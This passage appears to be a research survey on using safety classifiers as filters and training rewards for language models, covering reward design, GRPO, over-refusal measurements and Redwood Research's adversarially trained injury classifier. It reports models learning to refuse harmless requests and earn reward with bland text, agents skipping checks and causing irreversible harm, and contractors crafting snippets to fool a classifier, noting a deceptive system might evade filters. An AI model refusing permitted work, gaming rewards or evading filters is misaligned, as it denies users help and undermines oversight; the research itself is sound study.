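In tests on five datasets, using both the classifier and human raters, the method reduced non-normative text by 27% to 61%, depending on the dataset. The classifier agreed with human judgements 81% to 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to push a generator in the right direction, but much too inaccurate to enforce a constraint. If the classifier missed even a few percent of violations, no amount of further training against it would have removed them.

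### Three shapes of reward

A developer can turn the same classifier's output into different rewards. A yes-or-no verdict gives 1 to outputs on the right side of a threshold and 0 to the rest. A second possibility is to use the classifier's probability that the output is safe. Lee and colleagues did this with a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" as its next token. They divided the probability of one answer by the sum of both:

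r = p(safe) / ( p(safe) + p(unsafe) )

The division removes the effect of any probability the guard model gives to other words. If it gives 0.72 to "safe" and 0.08 to "unsafe", the reward is 0.9. Lee and colleagues added a reward of 0 or 1 for formatting the reasoning correctly.

The developer can also use the log-odds, ln( p(safe) / p(unsafe) ), as the reward. They have no upper or lower limit. The table compares the three rewards for a threshold of 1%.

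| Estimated probability of violation | Yes-or-no verdict | Probability of "safe" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9999 | 9.2 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

The first two rows show that replacing a strict filter with the probability reward loses most of the filter's strictness. Redwood's thresholds were around 0.2%, so its filter would have rejected an output that scored 2%, but the probability reward gives that output nearly the maximum reward. At β = 0.1, the optimum favours an output that scores 0.01% over one that scores 2% by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 22,000 when the verdict is the reward.

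Log-odds preserve the distinction, since the two outputs differ by 5.3 points. But they also keep rewarding extra certainty long after it has stopped mattering. Reducing the chance of violation from 0.01% to 0.0001% adds another 4.6 points, which could easily outweigh the drift penalty and push the generator towards whatever text the classifier scores as safest. Capping the reward would avoid this, but the cap would be another setting to choose.

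The probability reward has another weakness if the classifier is nearly always certain. Training depends on differences in reward between outputs. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the generator complies in all eight samples, though some answers are more detailed than others and one includes a warning. If the classifier scores all eight close to zero, training can't favor the answers that are closer to acceptable, and the reward stays near zero until the generator happens to produce a full refusal.

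Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that sharply peaked probabilities make safety classifiers good filters but unusable as rewards for reinforcement learning. "Unusable" is too strong, since Peng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both made some progress with classifier rewards. The problem also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight scores between 0.0001 and 0.0003 produce almost the same advantages as eight scores between 0.1 and 0.3. The signal is then strong enough but may be noise, because nobody trained the classifier to make such small differences meaningful.

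Jiang and colleagues built a reward model that reads a written safety rule along with the conversation, and its intermediate scores are meant to indicate degrees of safety. Part of its training used pairs of rules, one stricter than the other, and taught the model to give the same response lower log-odds of being safe under the stricter rule. A response that breaks even a lenient rule should therefore score lower than one that breaks only a strict rule.

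They tested the new reward model by using it to train Mistral-7B, a language model with little safety training, to follow rules written for five settings, such as a film production company. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles PPO without the additional network. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. In the film setting, training with Llama Guard 3 as the safety component led to a safety score of 0.778 and a helpfulness score of 4.275, compared with 0.810 and 4.928 with the new reward model. The new reward model also led to higher scores on both measures in the other four settings.

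This is consistent with the argument about peaked scores but does not establish it. The new model was also better at applying unfamiliar rules, and that alone might have improved the results. A cleaner test would keep one classifier and change only the shape of the reward.

### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

A developer can also build the filter into the generator without reinforcement learning, by sampling outputs from the base generator, discarding those the classifier rejects, and fine-tuning the generator to imitate the rest. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the result is the filtered distribution, which reinforcement learning also approaches as β shrinks. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects the two methods through fine-tuning on weighted examples. If each of the base generator's outputs has weight exp(r/β), a perfect fit gives exactly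 the optimum π\* derived above. Discarding the rejected outputs is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

Imitation and reinforcement learning differ when the generator does not match the target exactly. Imitation, like distributional policy gradient methods, minimises the divergence from the target to the generator, KL(π\* ‖ π). This heavily penalises neglecting good outputs and only lightly penalises keeping a few bad ones. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π\*), which penalises bad outputs more heavily and tolerates lost variety more. In principle, reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to enforcing a constraint, and imitation is better at preserving style.

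Imitation also provides a weak training signal when violations are rare. Lee and colleagues prove that if the generator's divergence from the filtered distribution is δ nats, the classifier rejects at most 1 − e^(−δ) of its outputs. Redwood's base generator, with its 2.4% violation rate, would start only 0.024 nats from a perfectly filtered version. Fine-tuning would have to reduce this divergence to a millionth of a nat to guarantee a violation rate of one in a million. The total loss on a sentence is usually tens of nats, so errors in imitating ordinary prose could easily outweigh the part of the loss that concerns injuries.

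Even so, imitation did better than GRPO on safety in the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues' method had a safety average of 29.7%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO (lower is better). Its average score on four reasoning benchmarks was slightly worse, at 44.0% against 45.7%. It took about three hours, including data generation, while GRPO took 21, largely because GRPO has to keep generating new outputs as the model changes.

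But the imitation method had help that GRPO lacked. When collecting responses to harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues put an instruction before each prompt, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They then trained the model to give the same responses without the instruction. With GRPO, the model had to find refusals by chance. The comparison therefore shows that a supply of good examples is valuable, but it is weaker evidence about whether imitation or reinforcement learning makes better use of them.

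A further experiment supports this reading. The team filtered responses from Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, without the instruction. They drew five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the guard model accepted all five. Fine-tuning on this data left the safety average at 21.3%, slightly worse than the original 19.6%, whereas the version with the instruction reached 4.5%. Much of the failure comes from the selection rule. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, so the training data came almost entirely from prompts the model already handled safely. Redwood's procedure, which samples until the classifier accepts a response, would have kept more of the difficult prompts.

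Lee and colleagues also tried adding a drift penalty to imitation. On harmless prompts, they trained Qwen3-0.6B to match the original model's probabilities for every next token, instead of only imitating the tokens the original model had chosen. The safety average improved from 29.7% to 26.4%, and the reasoning score rose to 45.5%, almost as high as GRPO's. This took less than half an hour of additional computation.

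## What happens to fluency and helpfulness?

If a safety classifier's score is the only reward, a story generator can earn the maximum with bland, repetitive text, such as endings in which the gun is always empty. A chatbot can earn it by apologising and declining to answer. Declining or deflecting requests that the constraint does not forbid is called over-refusal. Most remedies add a second score for helpfulness, and the result depends heavily on how the developer combines the two scores.

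### Why refusals take over

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed TARS, a method for training small models to reason about safety. In early runs, they trained only on harmful prompts, with a safety score as the reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. When asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a model could earn full reward by apologising, writing nothing, or remarking that cocktails are sweet. The team also tested a model that another group's safety method had taught to answer in gibberish, which is likewise safe but unhelpful.

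The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because on a harmful prompt even the filtered distribution may contain little except refusals. Refusing is fine there, but the same weights also produce the answers to harmless prompts, so the model can start refusing those too.

Adding harmless prompts does not solve the problem if safety is still the only thing rewarded. Suppose the classifier rates a full answer to an innocent chemistry question 98% safe and a refusal 100% safe. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the refusal's probability to the answer's by 1.65. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Kim and colleagues used, it would multiply the ratio by almost 500 million. Under GRPO these figures are only a guide, but they show how a tiny bias in the classifier can favour refusals. TARS removes this incentive by giving full reward to every answer with a harm score below 0.1,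 although Kim and colleagues explain the cut-off as a way to give the model more freedom to explore.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effect on four reasoning models in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

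| Model | Harmful responses on HarmBench, before and after GRPO | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

Over-refusal rose most in the model whose harmful responses fell most, and did not rise in the model that improved least. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with part of the improvement coming from refusing more requests of every kind. The model that improved least also became worse at reasoning, with its average on four benchmarks falling from 67.7% to 63.3%.

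### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The Qwen3Guard technical report (Qwen, 2025) compares a reward for safety alone with one that also counts helpfulness. Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on 1.19 million examples. It labels a response "safe", "unsafe" or, if the verdict depends on context or policy, "controversial". It also detects refusals.

The team used the version with 4 billion parameters to train Qwen3-4B, a chatbot that can either answer directly or reason first. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe because they were uninformative. This left 13,700 harmful requests for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for direct answers. The team trained the chatbot with GSPO, an algorithm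 closely related to GRPO.

The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, so "controversial" responses earned nothing. The hybrid reward also used WorldPM, a model that scores helpfulness. With h for that score, the reward was:

- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the answer was a refusal
- h otherwise

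The minimum caps the reward, so an unsafe response can never score above −10, however high WorldPM's helpfulness rating, and a refusal can never score above −5.

The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Qwen3Guard had supplied the reward, so two other models judged safety: the guard model WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model. WildGuard also counted refusals. The last four columns give percentage scores on Arena-Hard (open-ended requests), AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (science).

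| Mode and reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
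| Reasoning, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything in the test. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so most of these refusals were appropriate. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. At least 135 of those must have been harmless, which is nearly two-thirds of the harmless prompts.

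Even so, the model continued to answer prompts outside the test. Its math scores rose slightly, and it lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that resembled the WildJailbreak prompts, including harmless imitations of them.

With the hybrid reward, the model refused less often than before training, yet WildGuard rated 98.1% of its direct answers safe. The model had learned other ways to respond safely to harmful requests. Qwen3-235B, a stricter judge even before training, rated 86.5% of the answers safe. By its ratings, training still removed about three-quarters of the unsafe answers. The two judges agreed almost completely about the guard-only model, probably because refusals are easier to judge than partly helpful answers.

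The hybrid reward left more violations than the guard-only reward according to both judges, and 45 times as many in direct answers according to Qwen3-235B. The reward formulas may explain some of this. The guard-only reward required the label "safe", while the hybrid reward penalised responses labelled "unsafe". The Qwen team does not say how the hybrid reward treated "controversial" responses. If it did not penalise them, its rule was easier to satisfy.

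The effects on reasoning benchmarks were mixed, and mostly within two or three points. The hybrid model improved on Arena-Hard in both modes. The largest loss was on GPQA in reasoning mode, from 55.9 to 51.2. Qwen concludes that the guard-only model's refusals did not noticeably affect the objective benchmarks. The scores for direct answers are consistent with this, but in reasoning mode the guard-only model also lost 2.8 points on GPQA, and Qwen gives no margins of error.

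### Scoring the same three answers

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars, and the generator produces three answers. The first gives step-by-step instructions for opening a particular model. The second is only "I can't help with that." The third describes common methods in general terms and explains how to protect a car against them. In this example, their helpfulness scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, and their safety scores are 0, 1 and 1.

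The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, h + w·s, where h is helpfulness, s is safety and w is the weight on safety. With w = 0.1, the harmful answer beats the third answer by 0.9 to 0.8. With w = 0.5, the third answer scores highest, but the harmful answer still beats the refusal by 0.9 to 0.6, so training will push the generator towards the harmful answer if it has not produced anything like the third.

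OpenAI instead multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A definite violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The model can therefore still get a good reward when it has to decline.

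TARS rewards only safety on prompts that the dataset lists as harmful. For prompts listed as harmless, it rewards only helpfulness, as scored by a general preference model. A second factor sets either reward to zero if the reasoning has the wrong format.

Finally, a developer can set budgets, such as harmful help in at most 10% of responses to harmful prompts and refusals in at most 10% of responses to harmless ones. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, starts from separate rewards and subtracts a penalty for each kind of failure. On a harmful prompt,

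r = 1 − p − λp

where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help, and λ is called a multiplier. After each training step, λ changes by half the difference between the measured rate of harm and the budget, within limits of 0 and 10. If the measured rate is 15% and the budget is 10%, λ rises by 0.025. If the excess persisted for 80 steps, the length of Han's main runs, λ would reach 2. Refusals on harmless prompts have a multiplier of their own. The penalty is still a weight, but training sets it.

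The table shows the three answers' scores under each scheme. The scores for Qwen's hybrid reward are based on assumed WorldPM scores of 4, −2 and 3. Those for the budgets use a harm multiplier of 2 and a refusal multiplier of 0, close to the final values in Han's best runs.

| Reward | Theft instructions | Bare refusal | General account and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
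| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen's hybrid reward | −10 | −5 | 3 |
| Product | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Separate rewards, prompt listed as harmful | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate rewards, prompt listed as harmless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Budgets, prompt listed as harmful | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Budgets, prompt listed as harmless | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

### When can helpfulness buy a violation?

A weighted sum makes avoiding harm a preference, like the five-point penalty for injuries, so a harmful answer wins if its helpfulness score is higher than a harmless answer's by more than the weight w. Any weight above 1 prevents this if helpfulness is scored from 0 to 1, but no fixed weight is certain to be large enough if the score has no upper limit.

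Developers do use summed rewards that let a model trade safety for compliance. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward with separate scores for safety and compliance, both from Qwen3Guard. On a sensitive prompt that the model ought to answer, safety adds 0.5 to the reward and compliance adds 1.0, so an unsafe answer that complies scores 1.0 and a safe refusal scores 0.5. Harmful prompts have no compliance score, so the model cannot make this trade on them.

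Raising the weight of the safety penalty can make training unstable. *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, combined ratings of therapeutic skill with a penalty for safety violations. Setting the penalty's weight to 0 raised the violation rate from 0.13 to 0.43. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training, so the developers settled on 0.1.

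Qwen's ceiling almost completely prevents the trade, because a harmful answer could outscore a safe one only if WorldPM scored the safe one below −10. A safe answer would have to be very bad to score that low.

If safety is a yes-or-no score, multiplying it by helpfulness prevents a helpful answer from making up for a violation, since every violation gets a reward of 0. But a totally unhelpful refusal also gets 0, so the reward doesn't favor it over a violation. OpenAI's credit for indirect helpfulness therefore matters because it raises the reward for a polite, informative refusal above 0. OpenAI's safety score is also graded, with intermediate values for borderline violations. An answer that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.45, well above the 0.1 for the bare refusal. Helpfulness can therefore still make up for a minor violation, though not a severe one.

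Under separate rewards or Han's budgets, a model cannot earn more by trading safety for helpfulness on prompts listed as harmful, because helpfulness does not count there. But if the car question were listed as harmless, the theft instructions would earn the highest reward under both schemes. This matters for a constraint like Redwood's, because a story prompt is seldom harmful in itself, yet the continuation can add an injury to an innocent scene. To enforce such a constraint, a developer would have to apply the safety score to every prompt.

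A budget does not strictly forbid violations either. While the measured harm is below 10%, the multiplier λ falls towards zero and the extra penalty disappears. If a developer used budgets with a reward that counted helpfulness on every prompt, individual violations could still raise the reward by making answers more helpful, but λ would rise to stop them if their average rate stayed above the budget.

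### How well safe-completion training works

OpenAI used the product reward in GPT-5. To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model resembling o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated both models' responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, which Yuan and colleagues treat as a tie. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time.

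GPT-5 Thinking also did better than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse: 90% of its responses were rated safe, compared with 85% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the smaller pair of models is better evidence about the training method. Even in that pair, the new method changed more than the reward, because an earlier fine-tuning stage taught the model to choose between answering fully, giving restricted guidance and declining with alternatives. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores.

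The remaining failures were often milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A graded safety score should encourage this, since it penalizes minor violations less than severe ones. In the controlled pair, though, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help.

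In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models from several developers using a similar product, but with a yes-or-no safety score. Their 805 prompts include benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56, and the mean across models was 0.42. No model could reach 1, because there is little safe help to give in response to malicious requests. On ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63.

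Uppaal and colleagues also found that general answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, because even without instructions they could reveal weak points or useful strategies. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were much less likely to be unsafe. In the car example, advice on protecting a car is more likely to be safe than an overview of how thieves work.

### The mix of prompts acts as a weight

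With separate rewards, the proportion of harmful prompts in training largely sets the balance between the rewards, as a weight would if they were added together. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts at a time, varying the harmful share from 10% to 90%. As that share rose, the model resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless XSTest prompts, and its reasoning became shorter. Adding harmless prompts that sounded dangerous reduced refusals with no loss of safety.

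Kim and colleagues also tried giving the preference model's score as a reward on harmful prompts. This produced a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, but over a narrower range. They kept the separate rewards because these let a developer choose more safety when needed.

Kim and Kumar (2026) later concluded in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning had only partly solved over-refusal. They scored each model by the quadratic mean of the share of attacks it resists and the share of harmless prompts it answers. A 7-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909. Their reproduction of the TARS approach at 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.892, and a new method that rewards the reasoning and the answer separately scored 0.930. These differences are hard to interpret, because a model that refused everything would still score 0.71.

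### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

If a developer sees too many violations and raises the penalty, the change may have almost no effect with GRPO, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation when it computes advantages. In the earlier group of seven safe outputs and one unsafe one, the unsafe output's advantage would still be −2.65 if the penalty were a thousand times larger.

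*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same problem in weighted sums. If the outputs in a group differ only in a secondary score, that score produces full-sized advantages no matter how small its weight. In the paper's experiments, changing the weights affected when a secondary reward began to dominate, but not the end result of training.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found that larger penalties did little to prevent harm by AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The requests were harmless, but a minority of cases contained a hidden hazard, so acting without checking could do irreversible damage. Each check slightly reduced the reward. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous cases before training, 99.7% after GRPO, and 99.1% after GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which Han also uses. When the penalties were multiplied by 4 or 8, most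 hazardous cases still ended in a violation.

Here the many quick, helpful successes outweighed the rare, disastrous violations in the average, and the model kept learning not to check from the groups in which nothing went wrong. Dong and colleagues' method puts most of the weight on the worst outcomes in each group. It reduced the rate of harm to 66.5% on this benchmark, while the model still completed 99.0% of the tasks that contained no hazard. On a second benchmark, it reduced harm from 31.2% to zero.

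### Making a budget work

GRPO can also make a budget ineffective. In Han's formula, the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)p, so raising λ multiplies every difference in reward within a group by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. In Han's experiments with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 under standard GRPO, but the harm rate was 10.2% with the budget and 8.9% without it.

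Han tried two fixes. One omits the division, and the other rescales the base reward and the penalty separately before applying the multiplier. Both let λ affect training, and the second led to less harm.

Unlike a filter, a budget depends on the actual rate of violations, so the classifier's average score must be accurate as well as its ranking. Han's scorer put the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 18% when it was actually 2%. Training therefore kept raising the penalty for refusals even though the model was well within its refusal budget, which made the harm budget harder to meet. Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled responses.

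With both repairs and a 10% budget for each failure, harmful responses fell to 4.8% of 1,037 adversarial prompts, averaged over three training runs. The rate was 8.9% with standard GRPO and no budget, and 7.6% with the budget but no score correction. On 100 harmless prompts that Han kept out of training, refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. Simply instructing the model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harmful responses to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the same harmless prompts.

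Tighter budgets led to less harm. In single runs with a different scorer, budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The 5% run had not met its budget when training ended. Its measured rate on training prompts was 9%, and the multiplier was still rising. A budget of zero would come closest to a constraint, but the estimated probability of harm is rarely exactly zero, even for a harmless response. The multiplier would therefore climb to its limit of 10 and stay there, acting as a fixed weight.

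## How reliable was the injury filter when people tried to break it?

Redwood tested its filter on random story prompts and also paid contractors to attack it. On the random prompts, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury before filtering and about 0.003% did afterwards. The contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the classifier, and 26 minutes after Redwood had trained it on earlier attacks.

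### Ordinary prompts

The 0.003% figure is based on very few mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues ran all four versions of the classifier on the 100,033 labelled test snippets, using the strict thresholds described earlier.

| Classifier's training data | Injuries missed (of 2,447) | Injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
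| Plus hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The filter's failure rate depends on more than the number of misses in the test set, because the test set has one completion for each prompt, while the filter keeps drawing completions until the classifier accepts one. Suppose the classifier accepts only 5 of every 100 completions for some fight scene, and one of those 5 contains an injury it missed. A test with a single completion would find a miss 1% of the time, but the filter outputs only accepted completions, so a fifth of its outputs would be injurious. As Ziegler explained to Filan, each extra draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

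To correct for this, the team gave each accepted snippet a weight of 1/a(x), where a(x) is the acceptance rate for its prompt. They estimated a(x) by generating 100 more completions. In the fight scene the weight is 20, which turns the 1% into 20%. The failure rate is the total weight of the accepted injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. Labelling the filter's own outputs would have been simpler, but it would have required a separate set of labels for each of the four classifiers.

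The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and should add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000. The final classifier's rate of 2.2 per 100,000 implies that its two misses had a combined weight of about 2.2, so both came from easy prompts. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimated failure rate to about 0.1%. Such a miss could easily go undetected, because the classifier accepts only one in a hundred completions for a prompt with that weight, and the test set contains just one completion for each prompt.

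The confidence intervals do not account for this. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, drawing new sets of prompts at random from the test set, with repeats, and calculating each set's failure rate. About 13% of such sets would contain neither of two misses, which is why the intervals start at zero. But no resampled set can contain a kind of miss that the original lacked. Ziegler and colleagues thought they had probably overlooked a few high-weight misses, which would make the true rate substantially higher.

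### How many outputs would a better test need?

Suppose a filter fails with probability p on each output, independently of the others. The chance that n outputs include no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a filter fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. A developer who checks n outputs and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that a filter fails less than once in a million outputs, a developer would need about three million labelled outputs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

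When Redwood Research announced its results in May 2022, it put the cost of labelling 30,000 examples at about $10,000. At that price, three million labels would cost $1 million. Testing for ten nines of reliability, the bottom of Christiano's range, would take 30 billion labels and cost $10 billion. Even that result would apply only to prompts like those in the test.

Comparing two filters also takes many labelled outputs. A developer would need about 1.6 million from each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3 failures per 100,000 to 1.5. Redwood found no change beyond the margin of error in the failure rate on ordinary prompts after adversarial training, but its test was too small to detect even a halving.

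One way around this problem is to loosen the threshold until each classifier makes enough mistakes to measure. Ziegler and colleagues tried 20 thresholds between 0.01% and 10%, and the classifiers with more adversarial training did not look noticeably better or worse. This makes a large hidden improvement less likely, though a classifier's mistakes at a loose threshold may differ from those at a strict one. The team also suggested using statistical methods that estimate the probability of a very rare failure from a chain of more common events.

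### Three kinds of attack

In the first round, contractors typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples.

For the second round, the team asked GPT-3 to paraphrase the hand-written snippets, changing the names and details but keeping the injury. They kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled these again. This gave 12,514 examples, the largest of the three sets, but only 21% were injurious, so the paraphrases had often lost the injury.

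In the third round, contractors used a tool to edit injurious snippets. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they would lower it. The edited text still had to describe an injury. This round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

The three sets together made up about 11% of the final classifier's training data. The 5% limit was about 25 times looser than the filter's own thresholds, so the filter might already have rejected some of these snippets. When the team tested the finished classifiers, contractors had to get below the real threshold.

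### What adversarial training changed

The final test lasted 14 days. Each day, every contractor attacked one classifier, which the team picked at random and did not identify, and other contractors checked that the submitted snippets were injurious. With the tool, an attack took an average of 13 minutes on the baseline classifier and 26 minutes on the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, though the 44-minute average is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

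The final classifier also rejected most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Most of the snippets that did fool it also fooled the earlier versions, so adversarial training had apparently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The attacks that still fooled the final classifier seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which one each had fooled. The worst attack on the baseline described a character who had lost his only hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. The attackers may explain this difference as much as the classifier does. Labellers disagreed about 10% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of the random ones, and Redwood's own researchers found more direct injuries with the same tool.

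Redwood wrote in its announcement that finding a failure of the baseline classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for $8. A reader objected that this compared a random search with a deliberate one. Later measurements support the objection, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes to find one. Most of the thousandfold saving came from looking for failures on purpose, and the tool made that search less than twice as fast.

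Another reader had hoped that adversarial training would make attacks harder by many orders of magnitude, and thought a doubling was not a substantial improvement in robustness. One of the researchers replied that the classifier was still hard to break by machine learning standards, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. The contractors' 44-minute average is consistent with this guess, because most of their examples were borderline.

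### The reassessment

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, Redwood Research conceded that its original post was too positive and gave a misleading impression of what the project had achieved. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

The filter still missed some flagrant injuries. A member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tools to construct a snippet in which a couple talk quietly about a garden, and then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. The completion trails off into an irrelevant list of patrol boats and night-time spying, and the generator would almost never have written it. Redwood let attackers write arbitrary completions partly to produce more examples, and partly because a future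 deceptive system might deliberately write something strange to get past its filter.

The team also found that the classifier had not really learned its adversarial examples. Most of the tool-assisted rewrites contained an injury, but the classifier gave more than 99% of those held back for validation a score below 50%. It still rejected many attacks on earlier versions at the strict threshold, so training had probably raised their scores from a small fraction of a percent to a slightly larger one, which was enough to block them but far too little to show that the classifier recognised the injury.

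One of Redwood Research's explanations was that it had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury ambiguous. In one example, a character mentions how easy something looked yesterday, which faintly implies that someone else's throat was cut the day before. Such examples could teach the classifier little about injuries like exploding eyes.

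The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could find simple tricks and use them repeatedly. With many small rounds of attack and retraining, these tricks would have stopped working, and the contractors would have had to find others. Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' style, which would slow them down without making the classifier more reliable elsewhere.

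Finally, the classifier was small. With 304 million parameters, it may have been unable to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples.

Because of these flaws, Redwood did not consider the project a clean negative result. The project showed that a team making many mistakes should not expect to achieve robustness easily, but it gave little evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on an easier task. A sceptic could reply that every failed project includes some decision that can be blamed, but later studies make it possible to examine some of Redwood's explanations separately.

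### Would bigger models and more rounds have helped?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack added a short string of computer-optimised text to the end of a message. The string did not change whether the message was spam, so the correct label for every attacked example was already known, whereas Redwood had to pay people to label its examples.

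Before adversarial training, size was an unreliable defence. Attacks on the film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Other studies have found the same irregularity:

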